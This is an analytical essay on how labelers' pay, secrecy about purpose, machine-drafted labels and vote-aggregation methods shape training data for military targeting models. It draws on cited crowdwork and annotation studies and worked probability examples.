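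When real threats are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most "threat" labels wrong. Suppose one message in a thousand is a threat, and labelers find every one but also mark 1% of the harmless messages. In a million messages, they would mark 1,000 real threats and 9,990 harmless messages, so about ten in every eleven "threat" labels would be wrong. If most of those errors came from one misunderstood dialect, a model trained on the labels would learn to associate the dialect with threats. If labelers were too lenient instead, the model would learn to miss real threats phrased in ways they had excused.

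An "extremist" label on a text easily becomes a label on its author. A labeler may mean only that one post sounds radical, but an agency that scores accounts by their posts could put the writer on a watch list because of a quotation or a joke.

Labelers can't visit the site of an airstrike, so they usually have to rely on sources they trust to decide whether a report about it is false. Political loyalty probably affects these decisions a great deal, though none of the experiments above tested it. If labelers on one side of a war mark accurate reports of civilian deaths as false, a filter trained on their labels will hide similar reports from analysts, including those whose job is to find out whether a strike killed civilians.

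## How pay, hidden purposes and machine-drafted labels change the work

The same person may label an image differently depending on how the vendor pays, what it reveals about the work's purpose, and whether a model has already drafted a label. Researchers have tested each of these factors with civilian tasks, mostly on crowdwork sites, but there appear to be no public experiments of this kind on military labeling.

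### Paying by the mark, the item or the minute

Crowdwork sites usually pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per finished item. On Mechanical Turk, the client can reject the work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) explains that the worker then gets no pay for it and ends up with a lower approval rating, which is the share of past submissions that clients accepted. Many clients use the rating to screen workers, so a few rejections can keep someone from getting future jobs.

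*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, tested three ways of paying workers on a task that resembles searching drone video for vehicles. Workers looked at graphs of stars' brightness and drew a box around each brief dip that a passing planet might have caused. Most graphs had no dip, and the researchers had added artificial dips to the others, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to a payment method and chose rates that brought average earnings to between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour. None of the pay depended on accuracy.

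| Payment | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were right | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents per box | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.3 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers on the per-box rate drew about 40% more boxes than those on the per-minute rate, and more of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that such workers may "see" more dips without being dishonest. Workers on the per-graph rate went fastest and missed the most, especially on the hardest graphs. A vendor would therefore probably get more boxes around nonexistent vehicles if it paid per box, and more missed trucks if it paid per frame. Based on these results, paying labelers by the hour, as Enabled Intelligence does, favors care, though a daily quota would bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

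Unpaid volunteers had labeled the same graphs earlier, with a slightly different interface. They did about as well as the paid workers, and their accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder. This is mildly encouraging for the Ukrainian data that volunteers labeled.

According to Mao and colleagues, Mason and Watts found in 2009 that people who earned more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. Ho and colleagues, however, later found that extra pay could improve the work. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors. Workers who also received an unconditional extra dollar found 1.3 more errors on average than those who did not. Offering the dollar only to people who found 75% of the errors other workers had found produced the same gain, at an average cost of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

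Higher pay also helped when workers compared pairs of nearly identical images. But bonuses did not improve results when 400 workers transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech, even though those without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to whether extra effort improves the work. Workers who spent longer on proofreading found more errors, while those who spent longer on the clips did no better. Better pay would probably improve a search for small vehicles in a large satellite image, but it would do little to help workers transcribe a muffled Somali recording or identify a blurred object that could be a rifle or a hoe.

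Speed targets limit how much effort labelers can put into each judgment, whatever they are paid. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen, at about 10 cents a post. They had to check 40 posts an hour, which left 90 seconds to judge a claim about politics or a flood.

### Rejection and the expected answer

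The threat of rejection does make people work harder. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one spelling error, workers found 1.5 fewer errors than those without the guarantee. But the threat also directs effort toward whatever the client seems likely to accept. Ho and colleagues describe a worker as choosing the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

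U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how likely a label is to earn the payment and the bonus. Whether a label is true affects the result only to the extent that the worker expects the client to recognize the truth.

This matters a great deal for the man beside the field, though it hardly matters for spelling errors, which the client can check. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that the man is carrying a hoe, but an 80% chance that the reviewer will see a rifle. If she earns 5 cents for an approved label, she can expect an average of 1 cent for "unarmed" and 4 cents for "armed". She therefore has a good reason to give the answer she thinks is wrong, even before counting the harm a rejection would do to her approval rating.

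*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), by Shaw, Horton and Chen, compared 14 ways of motivating crowdworkers. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. The two most successful schemes each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One of the two penalized disagreement with other workers.

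Penalizing labelers who disagree with the majority works when the majority is right. If four of five labelers mistake a hoe for a rifle, the penalty falls on the fifth, who grew up on a farm and recognized the hoe. Labelers who expect the penalty may also keep their doubts to themselves, which would raise the vendor's kappa without making the labels any better.

Rejection can also drive out careful people. A sizable share of the workers who stopped searching for planets told Mao and colleagues they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some feared the client would reject it. If the least confident labelers leave the most ambiguous images to others, the final labels will reflect less doubt than the original group felt.

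### Labeling without knowing the purpose

A labeler who doesn't know what the labels are for can't judge which mistakes matter most. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the man is armed. If M is the harm from missing a rifle and F is the harm from a false alarm, marking him "armed" does less expected harm when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a labeler should mark a man "armed" whenever the chance that he is armed is above 9%, but if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the chance should be above 91%. A labeler who thinks the images are for a survey of farm tools would probably treat both mistakes as equally bad and use 50%. The buyer can put its threshold in the instructions without explaining it, so not knowing the purpose does the most harm when the instructions don't cover a case.

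Hiding the purpose also keeps useful information from the buyer. A labeler who grew up among herders may know that many of them carry rifles to protect their animals. She would have no reason to mention this unless she knew that someone might treat an armed man as a fighter. She also cannot refuse on grounds of conscience unless she guesses the purpose, as Kauffman did with the desert footpaths.

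In the main experiment on telling labelers the purpose of their work, Chandler and Kapelner (2012, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to click on the center of each cell in medical images. One group learned that they were marking tumor cells for medical researchers. A second group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest", and a third was told the same and that the researchers would discard their labels.

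Of those who knew about the tumors, 81% labeled at least one image, compared with 76% of those who knew nothing and 72% of those whose work would be discarded. Knowing the purpose raised the share who labeled five or more images from 37% to 46%, but made no significant difference to accuracy overall. Among people whose labels would be discarded, the share of clicks close to the center of a cell was about 7 percentage points lower, probably because they knew nobody would check.

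Volunteers reacted differently in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019), a field experiment on a large citizen science site. Telling them more about the result the scientists wanted or the work involved led to fewer but better contributions. Information about a task can therefore attract people or put them off. Few people would object to the purpose of the task in either experiment, so neither shows what would happen if labelers learned that they were helping to select targets.

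Armies have good reasons for secrecy. A list of categories shows an enemy what the software is meant to recognize, and the images show where drones have flown and how much their cameras can capture. A labeler who opposed the project could also sabotage it, for example by marking every rocket launcher of one type as a cement truck. Even honest labelers might see more fighters if they knew the client was looking for them.

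Hiding the client's name from an anonymous crowd gives limited protection, though, because the labelers still see the images. An enemy officer who signed up for the work could recognize his own airfield without knowing who requested the labels. Some of the uninformed workers in the cancer experiment guessed that the "objects" were cells. Security clearances address spying and sabotage more directly, and let an agency tell its labelers more. Secrecy is also common outside military work. Dias found that data platforms routinely conceal their clients and impose nondisclosure agreements.

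### Correcting a machine's draft

In pre-labeling, a model drafts the labels and a person accepts or corrects them. A detector might draw 40 boxes on a satellite image around what it classifies as vehicles. The labeler deletes the box around a shed, moves a few others and adds one for a truck that the detector missed. Pre-labeling can save a lot of drawing. The main risk is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

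Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 quotations from conversations about Covid-19 vaccines, using themes such as mistrust and the influence of family. Without suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels chosen by the language model GPT-4. When workers could see GPT-4's choices, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

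The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, although they also had to spend time rating the suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to contain. With them, the crowd found 19 quotations in which people based their decision on data, compared with 4 without them. An agency that counted threats in intercepted messages could see a similar jump just because a model had started drafting the labels.

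These themes had no answer key, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where the unaided crowd was wrong. The danger for testing is clearer, because GPT-4 scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen the suggestions. Enabled Intelligence expects to keep its 95% accuracy standard when it adds Seekr's AI agents, according to Edwards (2026) in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. If the people who produce the reference labels also start from the agents' drafts, the company could keep reporting 95% while the labels got worse.

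In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the correct answers. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognize without understanding the written rules.

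Participants also rejected correct drafts. In one table the drafted figure was right, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it. Everyone in the experiment saw a draft, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made without one. Still, it suggests which errors survive review. A labeler will probably fix a box that cuts a truck in half, but may well approve the label "armed" on a farmer when the model has misapplied a rule about visible gun barrels.

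Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a draft. They rejected fewer drafts, whether right or wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a vendor that hires people enthusiastic about automation may catch fewer errors.

Correcting draft labels would cost labelers more under a piece rate than in this experiment, which paid a fixed sum. If a labeler earned 1 cent per image and took 5 seconds to approve a draft or 20 seconds to correct it, they would earn $7.20 an hour by approving every draft and $1.80 by correcting every one.

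Labelers can also record their own labels before they see the machine's draft. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what short texts reveal about their writers, people labeled each text before seeing the model's answer. An expert then reviewed a set of texts chosen mainly for disagreement. The model had found some hints that people had missed, such as the one in "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the writer was a vegetarian. The same method could help with aerial images, where misses are harder to reduce than false alarms. But it saves no labor on the original labels, and saving labor is the usual reason for pre-labeling.

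### Language models as labelers

Some buyers have a language model label text without a human annotator, so the labels depend on which model they choose. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models' judgments of whether chatbot answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances were safe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, including pairs from the same company.

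The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models, all far behind the best current ones. Newer models may agree more often, though models that have learned from similar data can also share mistakes. GPT-4o's labels also followed its instructions when Oesterling and colleagues told it to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. When a model does the labeling, a person still decides what counts as dangerous, but that person may be the engineer who writes the prompt.

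A second model may not be an independent check on the first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had language models compare two summaries that the same model had written. The researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. These labels alone moved between 29% and 51% of the probability in the judges' verdicts toward the answer that the labels favored. An agent that checks drafts might be similarly swayed by a note saying that an expert had approved them.

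Buyers can also get machine labels without knowing it. Dias reports that the Brazilians with 90 seconds per post often turned to ChatGPT. Suppose a buyer hires five people who are each wrong on a fifth of the items. If they work independently, a majority will be wrong on the same item about 6% of the time. If they all copy answers from one chatbot with the same error rate, they will all be wrong on 20% of items, and their perfect agreement will look like a sign of quality.

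The US Air Force is looking for contractors to use AI on its own data. Colonel John Ohlund leads a team working on the Advanced Battle Management System, which is meant to move data from sensors to the people who need it. He wants better tagging in categories such as medical, air power and planning, according to Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*. Even a tag that seems harmless compared with "armed" could affect the choice of a target. If a model tags a report of wounded civilians only as "medical", an officer who searches under "planning" may not find it before choosing a target.

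### Whose judgment an approved draft carries

A person who approves a machine-drafted label has made some judgment about it, but the stored label doesn't show how much. She may have studied the frame for a minute or clicked after one second. When she can easily see a mistake and has time to fix it, the label still reflects her judgment. In doubtful cases, it is more likely to reflect the draft, and therefore the judgments of the people who labeled the model's training data or wrote its instructions.

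The people whose labels trained the drafting model may have worked for a different buyer. Suppose a detector learned from labels made under the rule "when in doubt, mark armed", and a second army uses it to draft labels under a stricter rule that requires a visible barrel. The second army's labelers would have to notice the old rule and undo it in every doubtful frame. If they caught these errors as rarely as the people checking emissions figures did, they would miss about two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and the second army would train its own model on them.

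## How many labels are turned into one

Several people may label the same frame, but ordinary training needs one label for it. Suppose two of five labelers mark the man beside the field, with the long object on his shoulder, as "armed" and three mark him as "unarmed". A majority vote stores "unarmed". If the buyer decides that one "armed" answer is enough, the stored label is "armed". Other rules store a percentage, such as 40% or 15%, or a separate answer for each group of labelers. If NGA set a rule for merging Maven's labels, it is not public. The evidence on these rules comes from civilian data and simulations.

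### Counting votes

An even number of labelers can tie in a majority vote. A person may then inspect the item and decide, which *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls manual tie-breaking. Some projects use a fixed rule instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of hate speech in African languages, including Somali, in which items split two-two between "hate" and another label were labeled "hate".

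A majority vote gives every labeler equal weight. It works well if each labeler is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. When three of five labelers outvote two who saw a rifle, the two have no influence on the stored label. If those two always differ from the other three in the same way, they are outvoted on every frame where the two groups disagree.

How often the vote goes wrong depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of armed men whom a labeler marks "armed", and specificity is the share of unarmed men whom a labeler marks "unarmed". Suppose that every labeler has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and that one man in five in this footage is armed. For 1,000 frames with one man in each, five such labelers would on average produce these errors:

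| "Armed" votes needed | Unarmed men stored as "armed" | Armed men stored as "unarmed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any flag) | 328 | 0 |
| 2 | 65 | 1 |
| 3 (majority) | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 53 |
| 5 (unanimous) | 0 | 134 |

A majority vote makes the fewest mistakes in total. The any-flag rule finds nearly every rifle, but more than three in five of its "armed" labels are wrong. It suits a buyer who thinks a miss is far worse than a false alarm and trusts labelers not to flag carelessly. Under this rule, one labeler who sees a rifle overrides four who see a hoe, so the person most inclined to see rifles effectively decides for all five.

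*xView3-SAR* (2022) describes a set of satellite radar images for detecting fishing boats. Professional labelers and software from Global Fishing Watch each judged whether an object was a vessel. If both thought so, the label was "vessel" with high confidence. If only the software did, the label was still "vessel", but with medium confidence. If only the labelers did, the confidence was medium or low, depending on how sure they were. The labelers could not remove a vessel that the software had detected, but they could lower its confidence level. A developer who treated all the "vessel" labels alike in training would lose that information.

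### Discussion and the last word

Adjudication lets annotators argue about the frame. If two of five see a rifle, they can point to what looks like a barrel, and the other three can reply that nobody carries a rifle by the muzzle. The method relies on discussion bringing out evidence that one side overlooked, and on people not simply giving in to the most senior or stubborn person.

The method is well documented in eye medicine, where specialists use it to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), specialists who disagreed graded the image again, up to three times each. If they still disagreed, a senior specialist alone decided the grade, and the earlier grades no longer counted. The researchers left disagreements between "no disease" and "mild disease" unsettled to save the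 specialists' time for patients who might need a referral.

They also saved time in a way that a military buyer should be wary of. If the software under test and the local grader agreed on an image that nobody had adjudicated, their shared answer became the reference, so the software helped set the answers it was tested against. For moderate or worse disease, these answers matched the adjudicated ones 96.3% of the time. That is reassuring for retinal images, but it would be less so for images of rifles if the software and the local labelers had learned from the same instructions.

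Discussion does not always change labels much. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), the majority vote of three specialists grading independently agreed closely with the consensus they reached afterward, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. But graders disagreed more often about patients who, by the consensus, needed a referral. A buyer could use majority votes for most frames and pay for discussion where labelers disagree, since those frames are likely to include many of the important ones. The choice of who makes the final decision can also matter. In the hurricane project, the committee changed about a fifth of the satellite labels that a reviewer had already passed.

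### From votes to a probability

With known error rates, the five answers yield a probability that the man is armed. Before anyone looks at the frame, the probability is 0.2, because one man in five in this footage is armed. If he is armed, two labelers were right, with a chance of 0.8 each, and three were wrong, with a chance of 0.2 each. If he is unarmed, two were wrong, with a chance of 0.1 each, and three were right, with a chance of 0.9 each. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

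P(armed) = (0.2 × 0.8² × 0.2³) / (0.2 × 0.8² × 0.2³ + 0.8 × 0.1² × 0.9³) ≈ 0.15

Now suppose that the two who said "armed" are much better than the others, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99:

P(armed) = (0.2 × 0.95² × 0.2³) / (0.2 × 0.95² × 0.2³ + 0.8 × 0.01² × 0.9³) ≈ 0.96

Nearly all of the change comes from specificity. Raising only the two labelers' sensitivity would bring the probability to 0.20, while raising only their specificity would bring it to 0.95. When people who almost never mistake a tool for a rifle report a rifle, their label deserves a lot of weight, even if they miss many rifles. Under this rule, less accurate labelers lose influence even when they are in the majority.

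The calculation assumes that, for a given man, one labeler's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But if the three who said "unarmed" were all following a rule that requires a visible barrel, and the barrel was hidden, they would be giving one answer three times. Counting that answer once raises the first result from 0.15 to 0.78. A vendor that trained its labelers together, or that shows them all the same machine-drafted label, should expect this problem.

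### What each mistake costs

The probability alone doesn't settle the label. As with a single labeler's doubtful case, the threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the man is armed, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, marking him "armed" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and marking him "unarmed" has one of p × C_FN. "Armed" is the cheaper label when

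(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which is the same as p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a man with a 15% chance of being armed gets the label "unarmed". If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and he gets the label "armed", even though the same labelers gave the same answers.

Counting rules also imply a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody wrote it down. With the five equally accurate labelers, a majority vote minimizes expected harm as long as a miss is less than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm and a false alarm is less than 6.3 times as bad as a miss. Acting on a single flag makes sense only if a miss is more than 205 times as bad as a false alarm. A vendor that adopts an any-flag rule as a precaution is in effect treating one overlooked rifle as worse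 than 200 farmers wrongly marked as armed.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers decisions where different errors carry different penalties, and shows how to avoid setting costs that are economically inconsistent. In an example from SLDS LMU lecture slides, a bad loan costs a bank three times as much as turning away a good customer, so the bank should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 3/4. The formula for this cut-off also needs an accurate estimate of that chance. With one widely used type of model, the cut-off that cost least on real data differed substantially from the calculated one.

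Storing the probability and weighing the harm of each possible error later is safer for a military buyer. If the vendor stores only "armed", the next user can't tell whether the labelers were sure or the buyer was afraid of misses. A commander who also fears misses might then lower the model's cut-off, and the same fear would count twice. Weighing the harms means comparing a dead farmer with dead soldiers, and a commander has to answer for that comparison in a way that a vendor's engineer does not.

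### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Knowing that two labelers were unusually good moved the probability from 0.15 to 0.96, but vendors often have no answer key that would show who the good ones are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patients' records, and found a way to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Vendors and researchers still use their method. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labeled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, sets it out as a loop. Applied to the drone frames, it runs as follows:

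1. Guess the right label for every frame from the labels people gave, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each labeler's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the most likely label for every frame.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates or the number of rounds reach a preset limit.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes the third step as

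p(yᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_M

where yᵢ is the true label of frame i, πₖ is the estimated share of frames in category k, and each θ is the estimated chance that a labeler would give the answer he or she gave if k were true. It is the calculation that produced 0.15, with estimates in place of the known rates. A later method, GLAD, also estimates how hard each item is, so that a wrong answer on a blurred frame does less damage to a labeler's score than one on a sharp frame.

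The Dawid-Skene method works well when labelers err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 labelers, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With five labels per item, a majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4%. Replacing the two bad labelers with mediocre ones cut Dawid-Skene's advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Its advantage was largest, up to 10.8 points, when labelers made one kind of mistake more often than the other, because, unlike a majority vote, it estimates the two error rates separately.

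Its weakness is that it rates labelers by how much they agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls it "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose 1,000 frames include 100 men with a rifle in plain view, 100 with a rifle slung behind the back so that little more than a strap shows, and 800 unarmed men. Two of the five labelers are former infantrymen and recognize all 200 rifles, while the other three recognize only the 100 in plain view. Nobody marks an unarmed man "armed".

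The software's first guess, by majority, is that the 100 men with slung rifles are unarmed. In the second step, the infantrymen appear to have marked 100 of 900 unarmed men "armed", a false alarm rate of 11%. The other three labelers get perfect scores, although they missed half of the rifles. In the third step, these scores raise the probability that the software assigns to its first guess, and the loop stops. The labels of the two infantrymen, who were the most accurate, now count for less than the others', and a manager who read their scores might dismiss them.

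Kohli (2026) saw something similar with real people in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, which applied the method to DICES, a set of ratings of whether chatbot conversations are safe. In the smaller of the two DICES collections, more than 100 people rated each conversation. Although the raters disagreed, the method gave its label a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations. It also estimated that raters recognized a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, close to chance. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. But if every conversation does have one right answer, some raters may really have been that poor at recognizing the safe ones, and Kohli acknowledges that the raw votes are not necessarily correct.

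Agreement scores also affect whom a project keeps. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, report on a project on Chinese news that replaced its least reliable labeler with one who scored well. Average agreement between labelers rose from 0.396 to 0.465 on a scale similar to kappa. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign of better data. It may be, but whoever was right, replacing a dissenter with someone more typical will usually raise agreement.

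Their software can also score how consistently people label the same item when they see it twice. This helps distinguish a careless labeler from a consistent dissenter, since the infantrymen would give the same answers both times. The other three would too, so the score can't show which side is right. Determining that requires some frames for which somebody knows the answer, for example because a patrol searched the man.

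### Storing the split

With a soft label of 40% "armed" and 60% "unarmed", training uses the loss

−0.4 × log p − 0.6 × log(1 − p)

where p is now the model's own probability for "armed". The loss is lowest at p = 0.4, so training pushes the model toward the labelers' split. Under a majority vote, it would push the model toward complete confidence that the man is unarmed. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that majority labels force models into false confidence about cases that are truly ambiguous.

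Soft labels record how the annotators split, on the assumption that the split is worth learning. Every vote is kept, but a careless label counts as much as a careful one, and people the vendor never hired still have no say. The two annotators who saw a rifle can also lose their influence if somebody later applies a 50% cut-off.

With the error rates above, a 40% vote share meant a 15% chance that the man was armed, but it is also easy to misread as a 40% chance. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating him as armed is 25%, so a commander who used the vote share would treat him as armed even though the probability is below the threshold. The vote share estimates how people like these labelers would answer, and converting it into the probability that the man is armed requires their error rates.

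Kohli's main experiment tested soft labels on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people who judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The uncertainty of a model trained on majority labels partly matched the disagreement among these people, with a correlation of 0.49. Training on soft labels raised the correlation to 0.64. Making the majority labels less confident by the same amount for every pair, which requires no extra labeling, did not help. Accuracy in predicting the majority's answer hardly changed, at 77.8% against 76.9%.

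Such labels are expensive to collect. With about ten labelers per item, the model got most of the available improvement in matching the overall split, but it needed 20 to 50 labelers per item to identify which items were contested. Five labelers provided 62% of the available improvement in identifying contested items. A small group's labels can differ from those of the full pool by chance. If 40% of all possible labelers would mark the man in the drone frame "armed", five chosen at random would still produce an "armed" majority about 32% of the time.

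Researchers have tried soft labels on satellite images too. For *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024), remote sensing experts cast ten votes on the type of land and buildings in each labeled area of ten European cities. The paper puts confidence in the human labels at 85% and argues that more experts could measure the remaining uncertainty better but could not remove it, because the categories are ambiguous. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) uses these votes for training, assuming that their distribution is closer to the truth than the majority answer.

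Simple methods seem to be enough. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large comparison in which soft labels, or training on each person's answer separately, did better than more complex methods. It adds that the scores in such comparisons measure how well a model reproduces human disagreement, not whether it makes good decisions. A model could predict the two-three split on every doubtful frame without helping anyone decide which men are armed.

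### Keeping groups apart

If two of five labelers disagree with the rest, a soft label records the 40% but not who they were. They could be former infantrymen or people who weren't paying attention. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early way to keep track of who disagrees. Its software learns to predict how each labeler would rate a new item. A developer then specifies what kinds of people should fill the 12 seats of an imaginary jury. The software draws matching labelers at random, predicts their ratings, repeats the draw many times and reports a typical verdict.

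Jury learning was tested on comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model, which gives one answer for everybody, missed individuals' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 points for Black raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65. A version given only the groups people belonged to had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning individuals' habits. This fits the later finding that demographic groups are a poor guide to individuals.

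The researchers then asked content moderators to choose juries, and analyzed 16 moderators' choices. About 74% of the original raters were white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original share of non-white people, and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. For the man beside the field, a developer could give eight seats to labelers who grew up on farms and four to former infantrymen. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If each group voted as a block, moving three seats to the infantrymen would change the label from "unarmed" to "armed".

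Jury learning makes the choice of labelers visible, but it gives the power to whoever chooses the jurors. The moderators mostly aimed for diversity, but an officer worried about ambushes could fill all 12 seats with infantrymen and leave everyone else without influence. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so a farmer's "vote" may concern a kind of image that no farmer in the data has labeled.

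*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adds groups to the Dawid-Skene idea. Its method assumes that each group has its own right answer for every item, and that a labeler either gives that answer or, with a probability the method estimates, gives an unreliable one. It would find that the two infantrymen are consistent with each other across many frames, and store "armed" for their group and "unarmed" for the other. Labelers who disagree with their own group lose influence, because the method treats them as mistaken.

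In simulations with 150 labelers, a fifth of them in a minority group, majority voting and Dawid-Skene got more of the minority's answers wrong as the two groups' views diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority answers that those methods missed, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of each labeler's reliability had a 0.81 correlation with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that ignores groups. However, the simulations favored NUTMEG because the labelers behaved as it assumes.

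Small groups' answers are still hard to recover. When a group made up 30% of the labelers, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its answers. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough. If five labelers are assigned to each frame at random, a group that makes up a fifth of the workforce would have no one labeling about a third of the frames. On real ratings, NUTMEG helped models predict what different groups considered polite, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think views on offensiveness varied more between individuals than between groups.

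Belay and colleagues sort labelers into a few clusters with similar labeling habits, based on how often each pair agrees and without information about their backgrounds. They take a majority vote inside each cluster and train a model to predict every cluster's answer. A vote among the clusters then gives the final label. A cluster of three people has as much weight as a cluster of eight, so labelers with common habits lose influence to those with unusual ones. If the infantrymen formed one of three clusters, they could still be outvoted two to one.

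The method did better than majority labels on most of 40 collections in 18 languages. For Somali hate speech, the score rose from 50.4 to 66.4 out of 100. But only 15 of the comparisons involved any clustering, because the other collections had too few labelers to group. Some of the majority-vote models also seem to have failed to learn. On Nigerian Pidgin, the majority model scored 23.5, about what a program would get by answering "negative" every time. The test labels were also majority votes, so the results show that keeping minority views during training can help a model predict the majority, but not that the minority had any more influence on the outcome.

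### Whether targeting has a right answer

An engineer could object that group answers make sense for politeness but not for targeting. The object on the man's shoulder either is a rifle or isn't, so at least two of the five labelers are wrong, and the only sensible aim is to find out which ones.

The objection holds when the task is to tell a tank from a truck. If veterans say "tank" and everyone else says "truck", it would be absurd to store a separate answer for each group. The difference probably means that veterans are better at recognizing tanks, so the buyer should test both groups on vehicles whose type it knows and weight their answers accordingly. A soft label can still be useful when a vehicle is blurred, because it records doubt about which type it is.

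Agreement among labelers does not prove that they are right. Five labelers who have never seen a decoy tank, for example, may all mistake it for a real one. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trained models for a child abuse hotline to follow the staff's decisions where the staff appeared consistent, and to predict recorded outcomes in other cases. They warn that experts may also be consistent because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

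The label "hostile" is different because labelers may disagree about it even when the image is sharp. Suppose all five can see a rifle, but two mark the man "hostile" and three do not. If "hostile" means that he intends to attack, the frame may contain no evidence either way. A method that scores labelers by their agreement can then only measure how alike they think. The *DAiSEE* clips raise the same problem because their makers used Dawid-Skene to decide how bored or frustrated a person on video was.

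If "hostile" means that soldiers would be justified in treating a person as a threat, labelers may agree about every fact and still disagree about how much danger justifies shooting. Estimating their error rates can't resolve this, because there is no error to estimate until somebody sets the standard. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats merging labels as a problem of social choice, like an election, rather than as a matter of combining readings from imperfect sensors of one truth. The sensor approach suits labeling tanks, but labeling people "hostile" in this sense is closer to an election, so it matters who has a vote.

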